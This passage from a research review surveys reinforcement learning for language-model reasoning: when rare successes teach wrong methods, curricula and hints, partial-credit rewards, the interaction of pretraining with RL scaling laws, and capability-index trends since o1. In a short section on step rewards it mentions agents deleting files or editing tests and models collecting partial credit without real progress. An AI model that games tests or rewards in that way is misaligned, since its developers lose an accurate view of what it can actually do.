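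The paper's simplest example is a type of text that makes up one document in 1,000. A training set of 500 documents has a 61% chance of containing none of it, in which case the model may assign it zero probability. The average loss is then infinite, even though the model has missed only 0.1% of the distribution.

The guarantee holds only if the training text contains good solutions to the relevant kind of task, so the choice of data matters at least as much as the size of the model. It also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters fits the training distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for choosing the best of N samples, but they do not establish the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning.

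### When successes teach the wrong method

Even a high success rate may not be enough. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, treat reasoning as a series of choices among skills the model already has. A checker sees only the final output. Their task-advantage ratio compares the chance of success when the model uses a given skill at a given step with the chance when it uses a different one:

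ρ = P(success | skill chosen at this step) / P(success | skill not chosen at this step)

On average, training makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1, whether or not the skill is part of the correct method.

In the paper's example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1", but accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Always writing "1, 1" therefore succeeds every time, while always writing "2, 2" succeeds half the time.

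Let p₀ be the probability that the base model writes 1 at each step. Its starting success rate is p₀² + (1 − p₀)²/2. If it writes 1 at the first step, it succeeds with probability p₀, because it must write 1 again. If it writes 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The ratio of these two probabilities, ρ, is 2p₀/(1 − p₀), which is greater than 1 only if p₀ is above 1/3.

| p₀ | Starting success rate | ρ | Success rate after training |
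|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.5% | 0.22 | 50% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 0.86 | 50% |
| 40% | 34.0% | 1.33 | 100% |
| 60% | 44.0% | 3.00 | 100% |

The model that starts with a 41.5% success rate stops improving at 50%, while the one that starts at 34% reaches 100%. The first model's initial successes come mostly from a method that can solve only half of the prompts.

The threshold of 1/3 also depends on the mix of problems. If nine in ten prompts were 2s, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 9%, because the wrong method would rarely succeed. Developers can therefore help a weak model by choosing problems on which shortcuts fail.

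Barzilai and colleagues also describe a task on which a model succeeds half the time and learns almost nothing. The model is given d numbers, each +1 or −1, and must work out which ones to multiply. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. Choosing correctly for one number helps only if every other choice is also correct, so when the model starts by choosing at random, the advantage of a correct choice is 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 524,000 with 20 numbers.

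If each correct step in a solution instead raises the chance of success by a fixed proportion, the number of training steps needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. Barzilai and colleagues think this case is closer to ordinary reasoning problems, where a mistake usually makes a wrong answer more likely. Their proof covers a simplified form of training that uses only successful attempts and leaves the skills unchanged.

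### Easier problems first

Developers run into problems their models never solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a problem "zero-hit" if the model fails every one of a given number of attempts. The simplest response is to sample more, which researchers tested separately in 2026. Other methods change the problems, the prompt, the reward or the model.

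Adding easier problems worked for Prakash and Buvanesh on their star-shaped graphs. The unsolved graphs had ten branches of ten nodes, and the easier ones had five branches of five nodes. After training on an equal mix of the two, the model solved about 85% of the hard graphs. After training on the easier graphs alone, it solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Other easy graphs did not help. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then answer. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up a neighbouring node and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Adding easier problems therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the base model, which must still solve some of them. The designer must also know which easier problems exercise the skill the hard problems need.

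Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the model's own results to choose training problems. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each maths problem, three times, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and applied GRPO to a range of problems with enough solvable ones to provide a signal. They ran three rounds of this, measuring the difficulty again each time.

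Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable. These counts are less reliable than the averages, because the 538 includes 86 problems for one model whose pass@256 scores imply only 53.

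The comparison may also overstate the curriculum's advantage. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 only from 17.7% to 24.0%, whereas Rahman and colleagues raised a much smaller Qwen model's score by 32 points with eight training problems. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training beat the curriculum on most measures. Measuring difficulty also takes a lot of computation, up to 768 attempts per problem in every round. Each round included the teacher's solutions, so the results don't show how much the choice of problems helped by itself.

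### Worked examples that disappear

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put two solved examples in front of some training problems. Half of the prompts included these examples at the start of training. This share fell steadily to zero, so the model eventually had to solve the problems without them.

The examples can raise a low success rate enough for training to make progress. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model sorted lists of words correctly 1.3% of the time without examples and 8.7% with them. With 16 attempts per group, that would raise the share of informative groups, those with both correct and incorrect answers, from about 19% to 77%. Training with the examples brought the model to 75.7%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary GRPO.

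The largest relative gain came on Q, a programming language used for financial databases and rare in pretraining data. A 7-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on Q solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning. It solved 5.0% after ordinary GRPO and 26.3% after GRPO with temporary examples.

Agashe and colleagues had to collect 50 verified programs for Q, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write the reasoning for the other tasks. The examples supply knowledge through the prompt, and the base model has to be able to use it. But with a different training algorithm, the examples lowered the Qwen2.5 model's score on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7%.

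### Partial solutions as hints

A developer with a complete solution can give the model most of it and ask for the rest. Cai and colleagues describe earlier research on this method, called a reverse curriculum, which begins training with the later parts of a solution. In the 20-step problem above, the model that gets each step right half the time would succeed in one attempt out of eight if it received the first 17 steps. Once it has learned to finish from there, the developer can give it slightly fewer steps.

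Training from partial solutions resembles the backward learning that Foster and colleagues analyse, except that the correct partial answers come from a person or another model. A partial solution also gives the model more information than the final answer does, and the final answer helped little when STaR used it as a hint on GSM8K. The method needs a full worked solution for every hard problem. The model must still be able to complete the solution from some point in it, and must eventually learn the opening steps itself, or it will depend on hints that users won't provide.

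### Rewards for intermediate steps

Partial credit can distinguish between attempts that all fail. *T1* (2026) describes training an agent that works by typing commands into a computer. Complete successes were too rare to learn from, so the reward counted the number of checks each attempt passed, which was possible only because the developers had built many checks into each task. The clearest success for this approach is still Sun and colleagues' work on invented programming puzzles, where partial credit helped a model go from solving none to solving every test puzzle.

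Reinforcement learning works less well when the model can't make even partial progress. *VeriGraph* (2026) reports that a base model trained to analyse data often broke the required format before its answer could be graded. Rewarding valid actions provided the first useful signal. *RLVP* (2026) proposes penalties for actions such as deleting files or editing the tests, so that attempts can receive different rewards even when they all fail. Such penalties can teach a model to work more carefully, but not how to fix a bug.

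Step rewards can also come from another model that tries to finish the solution from each step. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with helper models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. The helpers gave a nonzero signal at 50% to 60% of the steps, yet the trained model solved no hard graphs and often just repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers' approach was too different from the trained model's.

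A model may also learn to collect partial credit without getting closer to a full solution. In the Q experiment, ordinary GRPO, which already rewarded programs for each test they passed, raised the share of valid programs from 3% to 89%, but only 5% solved the problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar concern in work with Dafny, a programming language whose programs can include machine-checked proofs. The model quickly learned to score well on a staged reward, but that alone didn't show that it had become better at verification.

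In all these cases, the knowledge comes from whoever divides the task into steps worth rewarding. Training can then reward better attempts more than worse ones, but the model must still produce some attempts that do better than others on those steps.

### Demonstrations and learning from failure

Demonstrations from a stronger model can help even on problems the learner has never solved, and a small number may be enough. Cai and colleagues used about 60 teacher solutions per model over three rounds, and Gandhi and colleagues needed only brief fine-tuning to help Llama catch up with Qwen on Countdown. Larger sets cost more to produce, and Cai and colleagues note that they can make a model forget other skills.

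Demonstrations from a teacher supply knowledge that the learner lacks. This solves the problem for a small model when a larger one already exists, but the developers of the strongest model need to get demonstrations from humans or some other source.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) tests whether a model can learn without a teacher. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reviewed its failed attempts to fix software bugs and was then trained only on what it wrote about them. In separate runs on two tasks it had failed 64 times out of 64, its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29% after 40 updates.

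These results are weak evidence that the model learned to do something new. A model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would fail 64 times in a row in about 32% of cases, and one that succeeded 3.29% of the time would do so in about 12%. The training may have raised the success rate from nearly zero, or the first 64 attempts may have been unlucky. If the method works, it still depends on a base model that knows enough about programming to learn from its mistakes.

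## 2026: reinforcement learning tested across stages of pretraining

Most of the studies so far compared finished models, which usually differ in size, training data and age. A cleaner test is to save copies of one model during pretraining and apply the same reinforcement learning to each. Mao and colleagues did this with copies of OLMo 2 saved late in pretraining. In June and July 2026, two other teams published studies of models they had pretrained themselves, starting with copies from much earlier in pretraining.

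### Gains after 4 billion tokens

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 design on 50 billion tokens. About 20% of the text was mathematics, and most of the rest came from selected web pages. They took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and either applied GRPO directly, fine-tuned on worked solutions, or did both in turn. The practice problems resembled those in GSM8K, and each run continued until the scores stopped rising.

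GRPO already helped after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Those 4 billion tokens were only a fifth of the amount recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline for using pretraining compute well, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on about 3,700 times as many tokens before its reinforcement learning began.

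From 10 billion pretraining tokens on, direct reinforcement learning, without using any worked solutions, matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also beat fine-tuning alone at pass@1 when the fine-tuning used one solution per problem. When the fine-tuning used all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem, fine-tuning alone did better at pass@8 and pass@32.

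The early gains were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones, so the 18% is an achievable result at that stage rather than a typical one. They compare a failed run with a successful one that differed only in its random seed. The two earned almost the same reward during training, but on new problems the failed run got little beyond the small reward for correct formatting. Memorising answers would produce this pattern, and apparently did in Rahman and colleagues' Llama runs, but Bansal and colleagues suggest only that the model fell into "a distinct failure mode". Success near the threshold depends partly on chance, as it did for the small networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

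### Extra maths text or a larger network

Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. It improved the checkpoints, but throughout pretraining they performed worse than those fine-tuned first. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, which let them compare data and size directly, as earlier studies had not.

A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens scored higher on MATH both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger than the 1-billion-parameter model's. Mixing 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics, into the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from reinforcement learning much larger, and direct training now matched fine-tuning on single solutions.

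The extra text also raised pretraining compute by only 20%, while the larger network quadrupled it, because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

But the extra text was unusually well suited to the test. It included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, and developers can't always find or generate that much text so similar to the target task. The larger model was also undertrained by the Chinchilla rule, with 12.5 tokens per parameter. A fourfold increase in size may help more when the amount of text grows with it. A developer who cares about the final score, rather than the gain, still benefits from the larger network's higher starting point.

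### More attempts per problem

Sampling more attempts per problem might make up for a weak model's low success rate. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and two sets of 10,000 GSM8K-style questions, one easy and one hard. The model had solved each easy question in at least 16 of 64 attempts and each hard question in at most 8. On each set, they compared GRPO using 5 attempts per question with GRPO using 64.

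The model reached similar final scores with 5 and 64 attempts per question. It learned more from each question with 64 attempts but needed much less computation with 5, particularly on the hard questions.

The earlier formula for informative groups helps explain this. If the model solves a question once in 64 attempts on average, a group of 64 attempts has a 63% chance of being informative, and a group of 5 has a 7.6% chance. But 64 attempts make almost 13 groups of 5, each on a different question, and on average about one will be informative. For rare successes, the total number of attempts therefore matters more than the size of each group. The experiment doesn't show what happens when successes are much rarer, because the model could sometimes solve many of the hard questions.

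### The starting score as a forecast

Bansal and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, using little compute, whether reinforcement learning will work. They plotted each checkpoint's pass@k before training against its pass@k afterwards, for GSM8K and MATH. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher one afterwards, including those from the larger model and from the version with extra maths text. So a developer could sample from several base models on the intended task and choose the one with the best pass@k.

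A model's starting score predicts its final score better than it predicts the gain from training. A model that starts at 30% would probably finish above one that starts at 10% even if training added the same amount to both. Models with similar starting scores can also improve by very different amounts, as two OLMo 2 checkpoints with the same pass@1 did in Mao and colleagues' study. Pass@k might have distinguished them, but nobody has published that check.

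### Expansion without fine-tuning, sharpening after it

The same experiments suggest one reason researchers disagree about sharpening and expansion. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. When they fine-tuned the checkpoint first, fine-tuning raised pass@32 a good deal, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so it had less left to discover.

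However, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. Direct training counts as expansion largely because it started from a much weaker model. Thirty-two attempts is also a small number for this question, since some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested caught up only after hundreds. Fine-tuning can't be the only cause of sharpening, because Yue and colleagues found sharpening when they trained a Qwen2.5 base model directly. Qwen's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have an effect similar to fine-tuning.

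Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues then averaged the updates from the two methods at every step. This preserved abilities outside mathematics and gave the highest pass@32 of any recipe that used one solution per problem, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

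### A chess version of the training pipeline

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how pretraining changes the gain from each additional unit of reinforcement learning. Measuring this takes many training runs, which would be very expensive with ordinary language models, so the researchers used chess. Their models write moves instead of words and need a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. The researchers could also control exactly which games a model was trained on.

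The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, which served as a chain of thought. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles with one correct line of play, rewarding a model only if it found every move in that line.

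The reinforcement learning stage covered 36 combinations of model size (20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters) and amount of pretraining. For their main analysis, Shen and colleagues used puzzles of intermediate difficulty, on which few models scored close to perfect.

### The S-shaped curve behind the law

Their analysis builds on Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who had studied how the score of a single model grows during reinforcement learning. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

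R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and s determines how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for these experiments. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

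They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A low final score can therefore result from the recipe rather than the base model. Most other choices they tested, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

The base model mattered too. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model overtook the smaller one with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But the two models differ in more than size, and Khatri and colleagues did not vary how much pretraining each had received.

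### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Most of the chess runs were too short to approach a ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore treated the middle of the S-curve as a straight line, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They then related the height and slope of that line to the model's pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

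R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning with compute C. L is the pretraining loss on human games the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, set at 10²⁰ calculations. At that amount the bracket is zero, so f(L) is the model's score there. The slope g(N, T) is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute.

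The function f rises steeply as the loss falls, so small improvements in predicting human moves go with much higher puzzle scores after training. With the fitted values, a loss of 0.55 gives a score of 14%, a loss of 0.50 gives 24%, and a loss of 0.45 gives 43%.

Loss and score became more closely correlated as reinforcement learning went on. The rank correlation between them had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest reference compute, 10¹⁶ calculations, and 0.99 at 10²⁰. A magnitude of 1 would mean that ordering the models by loss also ordered them perfectly by score. More reinforcement learning did not make up for differences in pretraining within this range. Chen and colleagues' warning that loss can be a poor guide to coverage may still hold for checkpoints that are much closer together.

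The slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). Together, the two terms mean that a better-pretrained model starts ahead and improves faster. For example, using invented numbers, model A might score 30% at the reference compute and gain 5 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 45% and gains 8.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
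| Reference amount | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| 10 times as much | 35% | 53% | 18 points |
| 100 times as much | 40% | 61% | 21 points |

The gap widens because a better base model gains more from each unit of reinforcement learning, a property called complementarity. If the slopes were equal, the gap would stay at 15 points however much training followed.

### Where the steeper slope comes from

An S-curve rises slowly at the start, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. A stronger model can therefore improve faster because it has reached the middle while a weaker one is still near the bottom, and the weaker one may speed up later. A higher ceiling also makes the middle of the curve steeper.

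Shen and colleagues found evidence that ceilings do differ. Only the runs of the 20-million-parameter models came close enough to levelling off to estimate a ceiling. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. At least at this size, better pretraining seems to raise the ceiling as well as the starting point.

The relationship did not hold on the easiest puzzles. The larger and longer-trained models soon solved nearly all of them, so these models' slopes were small. The law describes tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy, and Shen and colleagues present it as a local trend. Anyone measuring complementarity on a test that strong models have almost mastered would wrongly conclude that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning less useful.

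The law predicted scores well within its range. When the researchers predicted each run's score from the other runs, using only model size and tokens, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for that model was 4.8 points.

### Tokens or parameters

The slope depended more on pretraining tokens than on model size. Shen and colleagues fitted the law four times, each time leaving out one model size. Ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. The real effect of size may be smaller still, because the fine-tuning stage lacked an intended adjustment for long sequences. Tests with the adjustment showed that its absence had hurt small models most.

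Size still affects the other term of the law, because larger models usually have lower pretraining loss. So the chess results aren't a reason for developers to keep models small and only add data. The best number of pretraining tokens for a given pretraining budget stayed close to the number the Chinchilla approach gives.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a larger role for size. They applied GRPO to finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, training 63 models on about 50,000 maths problems. They describe the results in terms of the error rate, the share of problems a model gets wrong:

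log(error rate) = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model of size N, and k(N) is the model's learning efficiency. The table converts the fitted values for base models into the share of remaining errors that a tenfold increase in compute removes.

| Parameters | Learning efficiency k | Errors removed by 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
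| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |

Efficiency rises quickly at first and then levels off. The two largest models differ even less in percentage points. At error rates near the 49% and 44% that Tan and colleagues report, both gain about 10 points from a tenfold increase. For the same total compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead at first, because each of its training steps takes less compute.

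The fitted curve predicts that a 4-billion-parameter model would learn about three times as efficiently as one with 1 billion, but Bansal and colleagues' larger model gained no more than their small one. One possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues compared the total gain after each run had levelled off, while Tan and colleagues measured progress per unit of compute. Another is that the Qwen models were fully pretrained, whereas Bansal and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model was trained on little text for its size. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

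Tan and colleagues repeated the test with four Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same equation fitted, which they took as a sign that the pattern comes from the optimisation process and not from a particular base model. But the fitted values differed, and for instruction-tuned models with about 70 billion parameters they imply that ten times the compute removes about 21% of Qwen's errors and 16% of Llama's. So the shape of the curve may be general while its steepness depends on what the model learned in pretraining, much as in the earlier comparisons of the two families.

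### Dividing compute between the stages

A developer with a fixed compute budget can stop pretraining early and leave more for reinforcement learning, or pretrain longer and start reinforcement learning from a better model. Shen and colleagues compared these choices by counting the calculations in both stages, including those used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

With small compute budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because no amount of reinforcement learning that fits the budget makes up for weak pretraining. With larger budgets, further pretraining helps less, and the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

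The researchers then also used the law to search over model sizes they had not trained. The best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. The percentages are approximate because scores change little near the optimum, but the increase appeared in all their checks.

The increase may not continue indefinitely. Under the law, the benefit of pretraining runs out because the loss cannot fall below a minimum, while each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute keeps adding points. But Khatri and colleagues showed that real reinforcement learning runs eventually level off. At that point, shifting more of the budget to reinforcement learning would stop helping.

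Language model developers have moved in the same direction. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. The chess results don't imply that DeepSeek should have used 20% or more, because the chess percentages depend on how hard the puzzles are and how much compute each attempt takes, both of which are very different for a language model.

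Results also depend on how a developer divides compute within the reinforcement learning stage. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held total compute fixed for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and varied the split between generating attempts, updating the model and judging its answers. The best split changed with the model, the reward and the test, so using a single recipe to compare base models may favor some of them. Tan and colleagues similarly tested 4 to 32 attempts per problem and found that fewer attempts worked better with small budgets and more with large ones.

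### Flat pass@16 on chess puzzles

The law covers only pass@1. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, pass@16 rose quickly at first and then more slowly. For the larger models, it stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, while spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise it further.

To see why, Shen and colleagues tracked the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already probable. Some puzzles became solvable while others became harder to solve even with many attempts, which may be why the average barely changed.

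All these models were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, so the flat pass@16 fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning sharpens a model when it comes after fine-tuning. The smallest model doesn't fit as well, because its pass@16 rose despite the same fine-tuning. How much a model still has to learn probably matters too, along with the order of the stages.

### A check with mathematics

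Shen and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens. They gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on about 25,000 maths problems.

As in chess, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher scores, the connection became tighter with more reinforcement learning, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This is the best evidence that complementarity extends to language models. But the experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether tokens matter more than parameters in mathematics. Shen and colleagues describe it as a qualitative case study.

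### How the two studies fit together

The two 2026 studies appear to disagree about how early in pretraining reinforcement learning becomes worthwhile. Bansal and colleagues found large gains after 4 billion tokens, whereas Shen and colleagues concluded that starting from weakly pretrained models brings limited gains. They differ partly because Bansal and colleagues trained each checkpoint until it stopped improving, however much compute that took, while Shen and colleagues asked whether the same compute would have helped more in pretraining. A checkpoint can gain 16 points from reinforcement learning even when further pretraining would have been a better use of the compute. Problem difficulty also matters, since the most striking early gains were on grade-school problems, and direct training was already less effective on MATH.

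In both studies, relevant pretraining data increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than model size did, and longer pretraining led to higher final scores. Neither study found a minimum model size for reinforcement learning to work. With suitable data, a 1-billion-parameter language model could begin reinforcement learning after a few billion tokens of pretraining, and a 20-million-parameter network could improve at chess.

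Both relied on pretraining that closely matched the later task. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture has a higher share of mathematics than typical pretraining data. Four billion tokens of it include about 800 million tokens of mathematics, far more than the same amount of ordinary web text would contain. The chess models were trained only on chess. With general web text, the first useful successes would probably come later.

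The largest pretraining runs in the two studies were also far smaller than those of leading developers. DeepSeek-V3-Base took roughly 2,000 times as much compute as either, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. Shen and colleagues' prediction error was already largest when they extended their law to a model about three times the size of any used to fit it, so the law's numbers can't be applied to models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

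## How large a step the reasoning models of 2024 brought

The chess and OLMo 2 experiments measured gains on small models whose pretraining is fully known. For leading models, outsiders can compare only the finished products. Even so, o1, released in late 2024, is the clearest case of a new training method applied to a leading model after years of progress in pretraining, and two years of later results are now available for comparison.

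### A scale that covers several years

No single test works for the whole period, because a test that was hard enough for GPT-4 in 2023 is too easy for the models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

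expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 (both invented numbers). A model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score about 88%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110, the models at 130 and 150 would both score above 98%, so it would barely distinguish them. Results from models tested on both benchmarks link the two scales.

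The table shows scores for selected models from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all scores shift slightly when it adds new results.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
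| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score rose 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year. It rose 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, or about 26 points a year, and 19.8 points in the 18 months from o1 to Claude Fable 5, or about 13 a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits the same pace. Lee reports its score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

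The two largest jumps between record holders in Epoch's data came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record by 6.6 points, and o1 added another 6.0. No other new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1 then led the index for just over three months, longer than any other model since GPT-4, while the typical leader lasted about seven weeks.

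### A step and a steeper slope

The data suggest that o1 brought both a one-time jump and a faster rate of progress. The index rose by almost 13 points in the second half of 2024, whereas the later rate of 14 points a year would have added only about 7. Progress then stayed much faster than it had been before o1.

GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time, so progress after it looks slower than the general trend. Epoch's estimate is more careful because it uses fitted lines, which don't depend on single models. Epoch fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by 14.

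In mid-September 2024, the second line is about 4.7 points above the first, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier pace. Extended to September 2026, the first line would reach about 145 and the second about 165. The initial step would then account for only a quarter of the gap, and the steeper slope for the rest. This comparison assumes that models without reasoning training would have kept improving at the old rate, which nobody can check. Epoch also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the second line includes the effects of all other improvements developers made after February 2025.

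DeepSeek provides a smaller but cleaner comparison, since V3 and R1 share a base model. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7, a difference of 6.6 points. This probably understates the full gain, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, so V3 already had some of the benefit.

### Did the acceleration start before o1?

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, points to a different date. Across 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the best-fitting date for the change is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which, taken literally, would rule out o1 as the cause.

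The method probably explains most of the discrepancy. Epoch required the two lines to meet at the date of the change, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump and can only approximate one by starting the steeper line earlier. The two separate lines from September 2026 show the size of this effect. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other line in early February 2024, although the reasoning models behind it didn't exist until that September.

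Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released in the following six months. The series were the ECI, an index built from maths tests, METR's time horizons (described below), and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. On the first three, the most accurate option overall was two separate lines, one for models without reasoning and one two to three times as steep for models with it, with a jump between them. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data favour a step but don't prove one.

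A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change of pace.

The distance between two points on the index also depends partly on how the index is defined. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where moving from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as moving from 85 to 100. If 10 points represent a smaller increase in ability at the top of the index than at the bottom, the later slope overstates the gains. A measure in different units is therefore a useful check.

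### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

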